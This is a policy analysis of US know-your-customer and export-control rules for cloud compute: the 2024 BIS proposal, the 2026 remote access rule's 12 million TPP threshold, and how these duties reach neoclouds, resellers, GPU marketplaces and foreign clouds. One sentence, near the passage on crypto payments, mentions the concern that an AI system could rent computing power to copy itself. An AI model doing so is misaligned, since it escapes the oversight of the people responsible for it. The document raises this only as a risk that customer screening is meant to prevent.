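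The operator would also have had to judge what counted as a covered model. Until 2027, one way to qualify was to use more than 10²⁶ operations in training that cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. At 40 percent of peak speed, 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million H100-hours, so a run of that size would meet this test only if an H100 rented for more than about $1.42 an hour. The bill left the cost estimate to the developer, so the operator might have had to ask its customer whether the customer was covered.

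Operators would have faced fines of up to $50,000 for a first violation and up to $10 million in total for related violations. CalMatters' bill tracker, *SB 1047* (2024), lists the bill as failed after the governor vetoed it in September 2024.

A year later Governor Gavin Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, which followed recommendations from an expert group he had set up after the veto, according to the Economic Security Project's *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53* (2025). The vetoed bill had covered both AI developers and cluster operators, the companies that rent out the chips, but the California Legislature's summary of SB 53 (2025) describes duties for large developers and none for cluster operators.

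### A global pause button

A later paper, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), proposed something much more ambitious: governments would be able to stop any training run above an agreed limit, anywhere in the world. Large cloud companies would verify their biggest users, record what those users planned to train and confirm that they followed safety rules. Users who failed the checks would get no compute above the limit. The paper named Amazon, Microsoft and Google as examples of these cloud companies.

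Customer screening is only one part of this design. Manufacturers would give every high-performance chip a unique identifier, and an international registry would record its owner, location and declared use from then on. The registry would cover Google's chips as well as Nvidia's. It could also reveal a large cluster whose owner rented nothing out, which customer checks alone would miss. The chips would also contain other controls, such as a counter that stops a chip when it has used up its permitted number of operations.

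Most of this is far from ready. The kind of secure hardware Al Ramiah and colleagues favored would need several years of research, and the registry would have to track millions of new chips a year across borders. They did not assume that governments were willing to create such a system. They also acknowledged that a limit on each chip would not stop a developer from spreading one large job over many chips, so someone would still have to add up the computing power used across all of them.

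### Which assumptions still hold?

Egan and Heim expected their scheme to affect "a small number of customers for a small number of US compute providers". Heim and colleagues thought there were far fewer providers capable of hosting frontier training than banks. This still seems true of the very largest clusters, but it describes the whole market poorly now that neoclouds are growing so quickly.

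The small number of large providers was also the main answer to structuring. Heim and colleagues reasoned that each new generation of models needs about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold were just above the current generation, a developer of the next generation would need more than ten providers to stay below the threshold at each. Finding that many providers with enough chips and escaping notice at all of them would be very difficult. The argument is reasonable for a run ten times the threshold but much weaker for one slightly above it, which would need only two providers. The argument also depends on regulators keeping the threshold close to the frontier.

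Even using two providers would help little if all the chips had to be in the same building. In 2024 Heim and colleagues wrote that training large AI systems "requires physically co-located chips". Of the researchers' assumptions, this one has held up least well. A year later, Al Ramiah and colleagues cited research from Google DeepMind in which distributed training needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between groups of chips, with comparable results. They concluded that limits on networking were becoming less useful for preventing large training runs.

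Most of the researchers' worked examples use Nvidia's H100, but a threshold in FLOP applies to any company's chips. Their plans for other countries, however, depended on the United States and its allies controlling the supply of advanced chips, since the threat to withhold them was the strongest way to persuade a reluctant government. Heim and colleagues said this would work only as long as the allies kept their lead. The United States and its allies still have considerable leverage, but it shrinks as China's own chips improve.

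Finally, the proposals concentrated on training. Egan and Heim left the compute used to run finished models for later work, and Heim and colleagues included large-scale deployment but not companies that sell access to finished models. Focusing on training was a sensible way to find out who was building the next frontier model, but it is less complete for export controls, because a Chinese company can benefit from restricted chips by running models on them without training any.

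## What does US law now require when chips are rented to foreign customers?

US law still does not require cloud companies in general to identify their foreign customers. But it now requires a license for advanced chips in a foreign data center that gives a Chinese company access to more computing power than about 758 H100s. The same applies to companies from Macau, Russia, Iran and other places under a US arms embargo. This is the main requirement of the 2026 remote access rule, which BIS published on 19 November 2026 as *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule applies whether the customer trains models or only runs them, and in that respect is broader than most of the researchers' proposals. But it does not cover most of the world's customers or, very probably, data centers inside the United States.

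### Why renting was not exporting

Governments designed export controls for things that cross a border, such as machines, blueprints and copies of software. A customer who rents a chip over the internet receives only the results of its calculations, while the chip stays where it is.

BIS accepted this distinction in January 2009. In an advisory opinion, a written answer about how its rules apply, it concluded that providing computing capacity through the cloud is not subject to the Export Administration Regulations, the main US rules on exports of commercial technology. It confirmed this position in 2014. BIS took a similar view of software, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Letting a foreigner use a program on a US server was not an export, provided the user could not download the program and received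 no code, license key or controlled technology.

A data center could therefore rent chips to customers abroad even where sending them the same chips would require a license. In the column *Does letting someone use a GPU over the network count as an export?*, Ryuta Hamamoto, who writes for the Japanese company TIMEWELL, recalls an export control manager asking why companies work so hard to keep chips in the country when someone overseas can use them over a network.

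Export law did place some limits on renting. "Catch-all" controls apply when an exporter knows that an item is meant for a forbidden use or user, such as a weapons program, even if the item would not otherwise need a license. BIS emphasized these controls in its May 2025 guidance on data centers, according to Morgan Lewis' *Charting a Path to US Export Controls Compliance When Building Out Global Data Centers* (2026). But the controls did not obviously cover an ordinary Chinese technology company renting chips for commercial work.

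### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration tried to control the spread of chips much more broadly. In January 2025, days before Biden left office, BIS published *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and divided countries into three tiers. According to *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, most of the world was in the second tier, and Macau and the arms-embargoed countries were in the third. Each second-tier country would have had a quota of 790 million TPP, equivalent to about 50,000 high-end chips. A country could have doubled its quota by making commitments to the US government.

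An exception for small orders would have let a single recipient receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking* (2025). That is about 1,700 H100s.

The Diffusion Rule also set rental conditions for data center operators that wanted BIS's advance approval to receive chips. They would have needed further permission from BIS to let companies headquartered outside a list of favored countries rent infrastructure for training the most advanced models. They could still have rented out machines for running models and sold access to models through an API. BIS intended to prohibit those services only if it placed equivalent restrictions on computing resources in the United States.

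After protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and it never did. The rule remained in the regulations until the 2026 remote access rule rescinded it. For eighteen months exporters could not be sure which older requirements still applied.

BIS settled part of this in guidance dated 31 May 2026. Chips for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China already needed a license anywhere outside the United States, and BIS said it had never suspended this requirement, which predated the Diffusion Rule. A law-firm summary, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau Headquartered Entities Worldwide* (2026), advised exporters to keep applying for these licenses. A Beijing company's Singapore subsidiary therefore needed a license to buy H100s for its own data center, but not to rent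 the same chips in a nearby one. BIS also said that "bona fide" operators otherwise following the rules did not have to stop their ongoing use of chips.

### Which transactions need a license

The 2026 remote access rule was unusual from the start. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told The Next Web that this had never happened with a BIS rule before, as Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports. In Congress, the chairman of the House committee on China, John Moolenaar, welcomed the rule in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). (The text refers to "super intelligence" wherever older rules had "artificial intelligence", because of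 a recent executive order.)

Suppose a Japanese cloud company orders 2,000 H100s from a server maker in Taiwan and plans to rent 800 of them to the Singapore subsidiary from the earlier example. Under section 744.24, which the rule adds to the Export Administration Regulations, the server maker needs a license if it knows about the plan.

The delivery from Taiwan to Japan is a "reexport", a shipment from one foreign country to another. The rule also covers exports from the United States and "in-country transfers", in which an item gets a new user or a new use within the same foreign country. The chips are covered even though a Taiwanese factory made them, because the foreign direct product rule extends US controls to many products made abroad with US technology. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

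BIS identifies the covered items by their export control classification numbers. Advanced chips such as the H100 fall under 3A090, and computers built with them fall under 4A090. The covered items also include related items with encryption functions and the associated software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory, which BIS lists separately under 3A090.

Companies cannot avoid the requirement by building the chips into a foreign product. US export rules normally exempt foreign-made items that contain only a small share of American content, under what is known as the "de minimis" rule. Companies cannot use that exemption here if they know of a prohibited use at any point in the supply chain.

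Knowledge is the hardest part to apply. As in the 2024 proposed rule, it includes awareness of a high probability, so the server maker cannot protect itself by avoiding the question. BIS expects exporters and data centers to do "robust due diligence on their customers" and to look for direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the affected countries. A signed statement from the buyer may not be enough. Months before the rule came out, Morgan Lewis warned companies that standard contract language had not outweighed other signs of a violation in recent enforcement cases.

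The final customer meets the rule's test if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country in Country Group D:5, the export rules' list of arms-embargoed countries. Perkins Coie counted 22 such countries in early 2025, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Belarus. For this purpose China includes Hong Kong. The rule covers computing power supplied "to or for" the customer, directly or indirectly, so adding a middleman should not change the result.

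The Singapore subsidiary therefore counts as Chinese, but the test is harder to apply in some other cases. Several Chinese investors might together own most of a Singapore-based company without any one of them being its parent, or a Chinese founder might move a company's headquarters abroad. Due diligence should reveal these connections, but they may not trigger the license requirement.

The rule does not prohibit the Japanese company's plan outright. If the server maker applies, BIS will consider the application case by case and may approve it.

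### Twelve million TPP in hardware

The license requirement applies only if the data center provides a "significant" amount of computing power, which means more than 12 million TPP in total. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold in H100s is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758.

The threshold falls between 757 and 758 H100s. Perkins Coie's conversion of 790 million TPP into roughly 50,000 chips works out to 15,800 TPP per chip, which gives almost the same result.

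Newer chips reach the threshold in smaller numbers. Nvidia sells its Blackwell chips in racks of 72, and its specifications for the GB200 version list 720,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second for a whole rack. That figure includes the gain from sparsity, so the export rules count half of it:

TPP of one rack = 360,000 × 8 = 2,880,000

12,000,000 ÷ 2,880,000 ≈ 4.2 racks, or 300 chips

Four full racks total 11.52 million TPP, which is below the threshold, but a fifth would exceed it. The later Blackwell Ultra chips have their highest TPP in 4-bit operations. Nvidia lists 1,080,000 trillion of these operations per second for a rack, without sparsity, which equals 4.32 million TPP. It therefore takes three of these racks to exceed the threshold.

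In the Japanese example, the subsidiary's 800 H100s total about 12.7 million TPP. If it rented only eight, their total would be about 1 percent of the threshold.

The rule is less clear when a data center has many small Chinese customers, such as 95 customers with eight H100s each, or 760 in total. BIS's introduction to the rule refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in others to "companies". Under the first wording, each customer has its own total, but under the second the data center may have to add them all together.

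The threshold is far lower than thresholds designed to detect frontier training. Biden's interim definition required a cluster with the capacity of at least 50,500 H100s, about 67 times this threshold. A customer running 758 H100s at 40 percent of their peak for a year would perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations, just under a tenth of the 10²⁶ in Biden's order. That customer could still train useful models or serve a finished one to many people.

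TPP also measures speed, whereas Biden's order and the researchers' proposals counted total operations. A customer with 700 H100s does not get closer to the new threshold by keeping them for several years. This makes the threshold easier to check, since the provider needs to know how many chips a customer can use but not how much it has used them.

BIS totals computing power across "linked data centers", which are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data so that they work as a unified whole. A purely digital link can be enough. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to find out whether BIS might treat those sites as one, and to consider keeping the machines that serve Chinese customers separate. Sites without such links apparently count separately, which leaves companies some room to divide work among them.

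### Chips already in place

BIS covers changes of use as well as new shipments, so the rule applies to chips already in foreign data centers. If the Japanese company bought its H100s in 2025 for local customers and now wants to rent 800 of them to the Singapore subsidiary, the new use counts as a transfer. The company needs a license before the rental starts, even if it acquired the chips from another owner and had no part in the original export. A data center operator therefore has to keep checking its customers after the chips arrive.

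Many operators were already renting chips to Chinese companies when BIS published the rule. Those above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November 2026, to obtain a license if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". BIS seems to be relying mainly on the threat of cutting off their supply of new chips. That threat is serious for a growing neocloud, which has to keep buying chips, but less so for a company that already has all the chips it wants.

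The rule is also most open to legal challenge on these older contracts. Morrison Foerster describes some of its statements about the legal status of earlier deployments as "significant but contestable". An operator could cite the 2009 opinion that renting was not an export, or the May 2026 guidance that legitimate operators could carry on. Wiley Rein concludes that the new rule considerably narrows what BIS's earlier position protects but does not entirely overturn that position.

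Shipments already in transit when the rule took effect have a separate 30-day grace period if they meet certain conditions. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up sites to be among the main subjects of those comments.

### Recommender systems and five more countries

BIS made an exception for "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or videos to show each person. BIS reasoned that these do not pose the same threat to national security as advanced AI models.

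Knowing who the customer is does not help much with this exception, because a company can use the same H100 for recommendations in the morning and for training a language model at night. Some of the companies most likely to use the exception have reason to do both. Alibaba, for example, runs online shops and develops language models. A provider normally cannot inspect a customer's code, so it would have to trust the customer's description or look for indirect signs of how the chips are being used.

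The other main part of the rule now requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". A supplier to a cloud company based in Kuala Lumpur needs a license even if all the company's customers are Malaysian. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

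Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt in these five countries, as long as the exporter files reports (monthly, according to Stan). Amazon can therefore expand in Singapore more easily than a local competitor such as Megaspeed, which US officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips. The limits on Chinese customers still apply. If Amazon shipped chips to Singapore knowing that a Chinese company would use more than 12 million TPP of them, it would need a license under section 744.24.

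BIS also warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status in the US export control system, and that companies involved could be added to the Entity List.

### Data centers inside the United States

Readers can easily misjudge whether the rule covers a Chinese company renting chips in Virginia. BIS describes the requirement as applying to chips for data centers "wherever located", and according to Stan's summary, suppliers likewise need a license for any data center anywhere.

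But a license is needed only for an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer. When Nvidia sells a chip to a data center in Virginia, the chip stays in the United States, so it isn't exported. If it arrives from a factory in Taiwan, that is an import. US export rules define reexports and in-country transfers as taking place abroad, so letting a new customer use the Virginia chip is neither.

"Wherever located" most naturally means in any foreign country, including close allies such as Japan. The rest of BIS's explanation supports this reading. Its summary refers to "overseas data centers", its statement of purpose refers to computing power in "foreign data centers", and its provision on changes of use refers to the owner or operator of an "overseas data center". The press release describes a problem with data centers "in third countries".

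US data centers are therefore very probably outside the license requirement. A Chinese company that loses access to 5,000 H100s in Malaysia could rent as many in Virginia without the provider needing a license under this rule, though the provider might refuse for other reasons. US sites can reasonably be treated differently, since American officials can investigate a data center in Virginia more easily than one in Johor. But without a general duty to identify customers, nobody has to collect the information officials would need to decide what to investigate.

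Chips in American data centers might still count toward the threshold. If a company links a data center in Virginia to one in Tokyo and serves a Chinese customer from both, BIS could conceivably count the Virginia chips when it decides whether the Tokyo chips need a license. The definition of linked data centers could support this reading, but it would be an odd result for a rule about computing power abroad.

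### How the rule differs from customer screening

The 2026 remote access rule requires companies to investigate some of the same facts a KYC rule would, especially ownership, but it is structured very differently from the 2024 proposal.

| | 2024 proposed rule | 2026 remote access rule |
|---|---|---|
| Event that creates the duty | Providing an account to a foreign customer | Exporting, reexporting or transferring chips |
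| Companies responsible | US cloud companies, and foreign resellers of their services | Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers the chips, including foreign data center operators |
| Customers of concern | All foreign customers | Those with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country |
| Minimum size | None for identity checks | More than 12 million TPP |
| Data centers in the United States | Covered | Very probably not covered |
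| Foreign-owned data centers abroad | Not covered | Covered |
| Result for a Chinese customer | Provider records its identity | Supplier or operator needs a license above the threshold |

The biggest difference is that the new rule applies to the chip wherever it is. A Japanese company renting out its own machines in Tokyo now has duties because those machines contain US-controlled chips. This lets the United States influence cloud companies that it could not easily regulate as businesses, and the first check can happen before a chip leaves the supplier's warehouse.

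But the new rule does not require a license for customers from other countries, however much computing power they rent. A cloud company could rent chips to a Romanian fraud ring using a false name, or to an Indian company training a frontier model, without a license. The provider has to learn enough about a large customer to decide that it is not Chinese, but it does not have to report who the customer is or what it is training. The rule therefore does little to catch malicious hackers or detect frontier training runs, which are two of the three aims of screening.

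BIS made customer screening an explicit condition in another 2026 rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which changed how it reviews applications to export certain advanced chips to China. Under the Federal Register's public inspection version of the January rule, the recipient must use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely, and total shipments of the product to China and Macau must not exceed half the amount sold for use in the United States. A buyer in China that receives chips under these conditions has a clearer duty to screen its customers than a US cloud company that rents out chips in the United States.

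### What Congress could add

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control foreign persons' remote use of a chip even when the chip has not moved. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* attributes the bill to a widespread belief that BIS's existing powers had a gap, despite fifteen years of attempts to explain how export controls apply to the cloud.

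The House passed its version in January 2026. The Senate's text is narrower, covering only IaaS. The bill does not appear to have become law, and both chambers would have to agree on one text before the president could sign it.

The Act now seems less urgent for data centers abroad than it did in January. BIS has shown that it can restrict much remote access by controlling the chips' delivery and later changes in their use. A court might still decide that renting an installed chip to a new customer is not a transfer, particularly given what BIS told companies for years. Direct authority from Congress would make that argument much harder to win.

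The Act would make a larger difference for chips inside the United States. Chips in Virginia are already subject to the Export Administration Regulations, but renting remote access to them involves no export. If remote access itself could require a license, BIS could apply the same limits to a Chinese customer using chips in Virginia as to one using chips in Tokyo. BIS could also hold the cloud company directly responsible without first having to find a shipment or a change of use.

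But the Act would only give BIS this authority. BIS would still have to write a rule, choose a threshold and decide which customers to include. It could limit that rule to the same countries as the current one. American cloud companies would then have to look for Chinese owners but would still have no general duty to identify their customers.

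## Do the duties reach neoclouds, resellers and GPU marketplaces?

US neoclouds and US resellers would have had the same duties as Amazon under the 2024 proposed rule, and the 2026 remote access rule makes no exception for small companies. However, a neocloud may know only the company that pays it. If that company resells access to the chips, there may be two or three contracts between the neocloud and the people using them. GPU marketplaces are harder to classify because it is not always clear who the seller is.

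### One set of chips, five parties

Suppose a US investment company buys 1,000 H100s and leases them to a US neocloud. The neocloud installs them in Norway, in a hall it rents from a local property company. It rents all 1,000 chips to a reseller in Dublin, and the reseller rents 800 of them to the Singapore subsidiary of the Beijing company.

| Party | What it can readily know | Duty under the 2024 proposed rule | Duty under the 2026 remote access rule |
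|---|---|---|---|
| Chip owner | Where the chips are and who leases them | Probably none | Needs a license if it exports or transfers the chips knowing of the Chinese customer |
| Landlord | Who rents the hall and how much power it uses | None | Probably none |
| Neocloud | Who the reseller is, how many chips are in use and for how long | Identify the reseller, ensure that it checks its own customers, pass on its training reports | Needs a license if it knows of the Chinese customer |
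| Reseller | The subsidiary's name, payment details and stated purpose | Run its own identification program, report large training runs to the neocloud | Unclear, since it never holds the chips |
| End user | Who owns it and what it is running | None, apart from answering the seller's questions | No license duty of its own |

The chip owner probably falls outside the 2024 definition of IaaS. BIS described IaaS as a service in which the customer contracts with a third party for access to hardware the customer does not control, but a neocloud that leases the owner's chips and installs them in its own racks does control them. Under the 2026 rule, the owner has a duty only if it exports or transfers the chips itself, and often the server maker ships them. Whoever exports or transfers the chips needs a license only if it knows about the planned use at that time, when the neocloud may not yet have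 met the Dublin reseller.

A neocloud with a Chinese parent is easier to deal with, because a license requirement applies when it buys the chips, regardless of who its own customers are. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) dates this requirement to November 2023.

The 2026 rule is most naturally read as placing the duty on the neocloud, not its landlord. The license requirement concerns exports and transfers of chips, and a company that supplies a hall and electricity does neither. The landlord is still a borderline case because one provision refers to the "owner or operator" of an overseas data center, which could describe the Norwegian property company. Neoclouds commonly lease their data centers. CoreWeave, for example, states in its *2025 Annual Report* that it leases all of its existing ones.

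The neocloud therefore has the clearest duty under both rules. The subsidiary's 800 H100s are over the 2026 threshold, so the neocloud needs a license if it knows who will use them. If a reseller wants 1,000 H100s and won't say who they are for, the neocloud has good reason to be suspicious. But a reseller that starts with forty European customers could add a Chinese one a year later, and the neocloud might have no reason to suspect anything unless the contract requires the reseller to report new customers.

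The Dublin reseller knows about the subsidiary but does not have the chips. As Morrison Foerster describes it, the provision on later changes of use concerns the person possessing the chips, which fits the neocloud much better than the reseller. BIS could argue that the reseller changed the chips' use by signing up a new customer. US export law also prohibits causing or aiding a violation, but if the neocloud did not know about the customer, it may not have committed a violation for the reseller to aid.

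The 2026 rule has a serious weakness, since the company with the information may not be the one that needs the license. The 2024 proposal dealt with resale more directly by giving the reseller its own duty to identify customers, though it would not have stopped the rental.

### When the customer is another cloud

A neocloud's biggest customer can be a hyperscaler. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft accounted for 62 percent of CoreWeave's $1.92 billion revenue in 2024, and that one other customer accounted for 15 percent. All other customers together paid about $440 million. CoreWeave could easily identify Microsoft, but it is harder to establish who uses the chips when a customer like Microsoft rents them out again.

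BIS's 2024 proposal would have required providers to collect basic information from all prospective customers but verify only the foreign ones. An American customer would have lost its exemption from verification if a foreign beneficial owner joined the account or if the customer resold any part of it to a foreign person. So if Microsoft rented some of CoreWeave's chips to a German company, CoreWeave might have had to make new checks. Microsoft would also have had to identify the German company, because BIS treated US resellers as providers. It is unclear whether Microsoft and CoreWeave would both have had to check the German company, or how CoreWeave would have learned about the resale unless Microsoft told it.

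Resale may sometimes improve screening. Microsoft has far more experience with export controls than a typical neocloud, so a customer that rents CoreWeave's chips through Microsoft may face a more thorough check than one that rents directly from a small neocloud. The quality of the check depends mainly on the last seller in the chain, because only that company deals with the end user.

Until November 2026, export law gave neoclouds little reason to investigate their customers' customers. Latham & Watkins explains that, under BIS's 2009 opinion, a company providing computing power was not the "exporter" when a customer exported data produced with that power. In 2011 BIS added that such a company did not need export licenses for foreign IT staff who could see customers' controlled data. BIS meant these opinions for particular situations, not as a complete set of rules for the cloud. But they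 let cloud companies treat export compliance largely as their customers' responsibility, and neoclouds grew mostly while the opinions were in force.

### What CoreWeave tells its investors

CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, lists the 2024 proposed rule among its legal risks in its *2025 Annual Report* and says it is monitoring the proposal. So the company still considered the rule possible well after President Trump had revoked one of the two executive orders behind it.

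In the same passage, CoreWeave says it has "implemented certain procedures" to comply with export controls and other laws, but does not describe them. The company cannot ensure that these procedures are fully effective, or that third parties outside its control have complied. It also warns that companies it acquires may lack equivalent controls and that bringing them up to standard could take time. Violations could lead to investigations, penalties and the loss of export privileges.

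None of this is evidence that CoreWeave's checks are poor. Companies write these sections partly to protect themselves against shareholder lawsuits, and a bank with an excellent compliance department might use similar language. The factual statements are more informative. CoreWeave sells partly through intermediaries and agents, in the United States and abroad, and it accepts that it could be liable for what they do. An intermediary may know a customer better than CoreWeave does, but one that earns a commission on the sale also has a reason not to check the customer too carefully.

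Screening creates a second legal problem in Europe, because a beneficial owner's name and address are personal data. CoreWeave notes that EU law restricts transfers of such data to the United States unless a company uses an approved mechanism. Opponents are challenging some of those mechanisms in court. The neocloud with chips in Norway would face this problem if it kept its customer records at its American headquarters, because Norway applies the same data protection law.

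CoreWeave is also unusually visible for a neocloud. Its shares trade publicly, so it has to tell investors about legal risks, while a private neocloud with a single site may publish little more than its prices and terms of service. It is unclear how far, if at all, US law applies to neoclouds based abroad, such as Nebius.

### How much work would a small seller have?

CoreWeave's revenue grew from $16 million in 2022 to about $1.9 billion in 2024, according to Fortune. A company growing that fast has to build a compliance department and data centers at the same time. A smaller neocloud may have no compliance department.

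BIS expected the work to be manageable. It estimated that an operations manager would need about two weeks to design an identification program. If the company had foreign resellers, the manager would need another three weeks to explain the requirements and help them set up their own programs, plus about ten hours of a lawyer's time. Each later update would take the manager half a week to two weeks, and a lawyer would need two or three days to review it. Handling reports from resellers and reports on AI training would add a day to a week each year.

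Even a small neocloud could probably spare five weeks of one manager's time, but it would have more trouble finding someone who can trace a customer's ownership through several countries. The Singapore subsidiary might present a genuine certificate of incorporation, a local director and a holding company in a third country. A large cloud company can give such a case to a specialist, while a small one may leave it to the salesperson who wants to close the deal.

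Resellers are likely to have even fewer specialists. Of the 1,812 telecommunications resellers that BIS used for its upper estimate, 1,791 had 500 or fewer employees, though most probably do not resell cloud services. BIS asked for comments on whether small resellers would struggle to develop a program. A reseller that adopted its supplier's program would still have had to question its own customers and judge their answers.

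BIS also left open how it would check whether a program worked. Slack, Duffy and colleagues at the law firm Fenwick note in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* that BIS was considering audits, government approval of each program and mandatory reports of warning signs. The proposal required none of these. BIS would have relied on yearly certifications from sellers and its right to inspect programs, so a seller that didn't follow its own well-written program could have gone unnoticed for years.

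The possible penalties were severe, however. Slack and colleagues note that a willful violation could have led to a fine of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison. The maximum civil penalty was twice the transaction's value. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, renting 800 H100s for a year costs about $14 million, so the civil penalty could have reached $28 million. That could have ruined a small neocloud, which might have decided it was safest to refuse all customers from certain countries.

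The 2026 remote access rule is less specific about what companies must do. It has a license requirement that depends on knowledge, but no list of required customer data and no yearly certification. In March 2026, Latham & Watkins advised cloud companies to screen customers, check where they connect from and log who uses their systems. These measures could help the Norwegian neocloud notice that a reseller's "European" customers mostly connect from China. They would be less useful if the subsidiary's engineers actually worked in Singapore.

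BIS has required more detail in one narrow case. Under its January 2026 policy on sending certain chips to China, the applicant must give BIS a list of remote end users from China, Russia, Iran and five other countries, according to the Federal Register version. The list must include companies located elsewhere whose ultimate parent is in one of those countries, so it would name the Singapore subsidiary. If the buyer works through resellers, it must get the names from them before the chips leave the United States. This brings more information up the chain than the 2026 remote access rule does. But cloud customers change, and a list from the day of the application could be out of date within months.

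### Who is the seller on a GPU marketplace?

A GPU marketplace adds an intermediary that may not own chips or rent a building. On Vast.ai, for example, independent hosts list their machines for others to rent. Some marketplaces have no company handling each transaction. On Akash Network, hosts bid for a customer's job, and a blockchain (a shared ledger kept by many computers) records the agreement. Customers can pay with the network's own digital token.

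The 2024 proposal would have applied to any US person that "offers" an IaaS product. A marketplace rental meets the product test because the customer can run software of its own choice, but it is less clear who offers the rental. If the marketplace signs the contract with the customer, takes the payment and pays the host afterward, it looks like an ordinary provider. If its terms say that the host and the customer are dealing directly with each other, it could argue that it is only a broker. BIS could reasonably have replied that the marketplace still offers the product, because its commentary described customers who contract with a third party "to provide access to this hardware", as a marketplace's customers do.

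The ownership and location of the machine would also have mattered, because the proposal covered only US infrastructure. A US marketplace might have had to identify a Brazilian customer who rented a Texan's machine but not one who rented a German's machine in Berlin, though a sensible marketplace would have checked every customer.

Token-based networks fit the proposal badly. The software that matches hosts with customers is not a person, so it cannot have a legal duty. The developers who wrote it may not handle the payments or sign the contracts. A US company that runs a website for ordering machines on the network might count as a provider, but otherwise the duty would fall on each American host. A host with one spare machine might have had only a digital wallet address to identify a foreign customer.

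The 2026 remote access rule does not fit much better. A host in Osaka with eight H100s provides about 1 percent of the threshold, so it needs no license even if a Chinese company rents all eight. BIS adds up computing power across linked data centers, but a marketplace that only lists machines does not seem to link them in the rule's sense, since each one works separately. A network that combines many hosts' machines into a single cluster comes closer to linking them, but each host would know only about its own customer and eight chips. The company that ran the network, if there was one, might see the total without possessing any of the hardware.

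### Accounts and payments

On an ordinary cloud, one company manages the customer's account and controls the machine, but a marketplace splits these roles between a platform and a host. The platform may have the customer's email address and payment details but no physical control of the chips. The host controls the machine and might be able to inspect the customer's work, but may not know the customer's name. To screen customers effectively, the platform would have to identify them and share warnings with hosts, or hosts would have to report suspicious work to the platform.

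The method of payment greatly affects how easily investigators can identify a customer. A bank has normally checked the identity of someone who pays by card, so investigators can start with the card number even if the platform collected little else. A digital wallet may not reveal its owner, although an exchange that sold the tokens may have checked the buyer's identity. Under the 2024 proposal, hosts on networks that identify customers only by their wallets would have had to start collecting names and addresses, which those networks were not designed to do.

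Egan and Heim hoped identity checks would make it harder for an AI system to rent computing power to copy itself. A seller that accepts crypto tokens from an unidentified wallet also removes that obstacle.

### Are marketplaces too small to matter?

A marketplace operator could reasonably reply that frontier developers do not train models on strangers' spare machines, and the arithmetic mostly supports this. At 40 percent of peak speed, a run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days needs about 32,500 H100s, or more than 4,000 hosts with eight chips each, all available for the full 90 days. Ordinary internet connections between the hosts would also slow training considerably, even with newer methods for training across scattered machines. Biden's single-site definition would not have covered such a run anyway.

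The market estimates from Epoch AI and Synergy do not show marketplace hosts separately, so the total supply is uncertain. The marketplaces' own totals may be inaccurate, because a host can list the same machine on two platforms or withdraw it at any time. But even a small share of the world's chips would matter for some purposes. If marketplaces connected 0.1 percent of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimated were in operation at the end of 2025, they would have about 16,000. That is about half of what the 90-day run needs, but 21 times the threshold in the 2026 remote access rule.

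The reply is therefore less convincing for export controls. Just 95 hosts with eight H100s each would exceed 12 million TPP. A company running a finished model does not need to connect the machines closely, because each can answer users separately. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory in total, enough for a model with several hundred billion parameters stored at eight bits each. For a large Chinese technology company, renting from 95 strangers would still be a poor substitute for a data center, because hosts differ in reliability and many customers would not trust them with valuable model weights. Marketplaces are probably a minor route around the controls today, but they can also list spare capacity from neoclouds, in which case a single host might have hundreds of chips.

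Even a very small marketplace can serve malicious hackers, who may need only one machine for a few hours to crack stolen passwords or run a fraud. BIS had this problem in mind in 2024 when it decided against exempting small providers. Its decision makes good sense for marketplaces that a company controls, because the company can check customers once on behalf of all its hosts. In a token-based network, thousands of individual hosts might each have to do the same checks, so the decision makes much less sense there.

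## Do the duties reach clouds outside the United States?

US duties can reach a foreign cloud company through its contract with an American provider or through the chips in its data center. The 2024 proposed rule relied on contracts and would not have covered most foreign clouds. The 2026 remote access rule relies on chips and covers many more foreign clouds, but only when they serve large customers from China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Most countries where these clouds operate do not seem to require them to identify their customers either.

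### Contracts and chips

A cloud company in Jakarta might resell capacity on Amazon's servers and also rent out 2,000 H100s of its own. Under the 2024 proposal, it would have had to identify the customers who used Amazon's servers, because Amazon would have had to drop a reseller that did not. It would have had no duties when renting out its own H100s. A customer who did not want to be identified could have moved to those chips without changing supplier.

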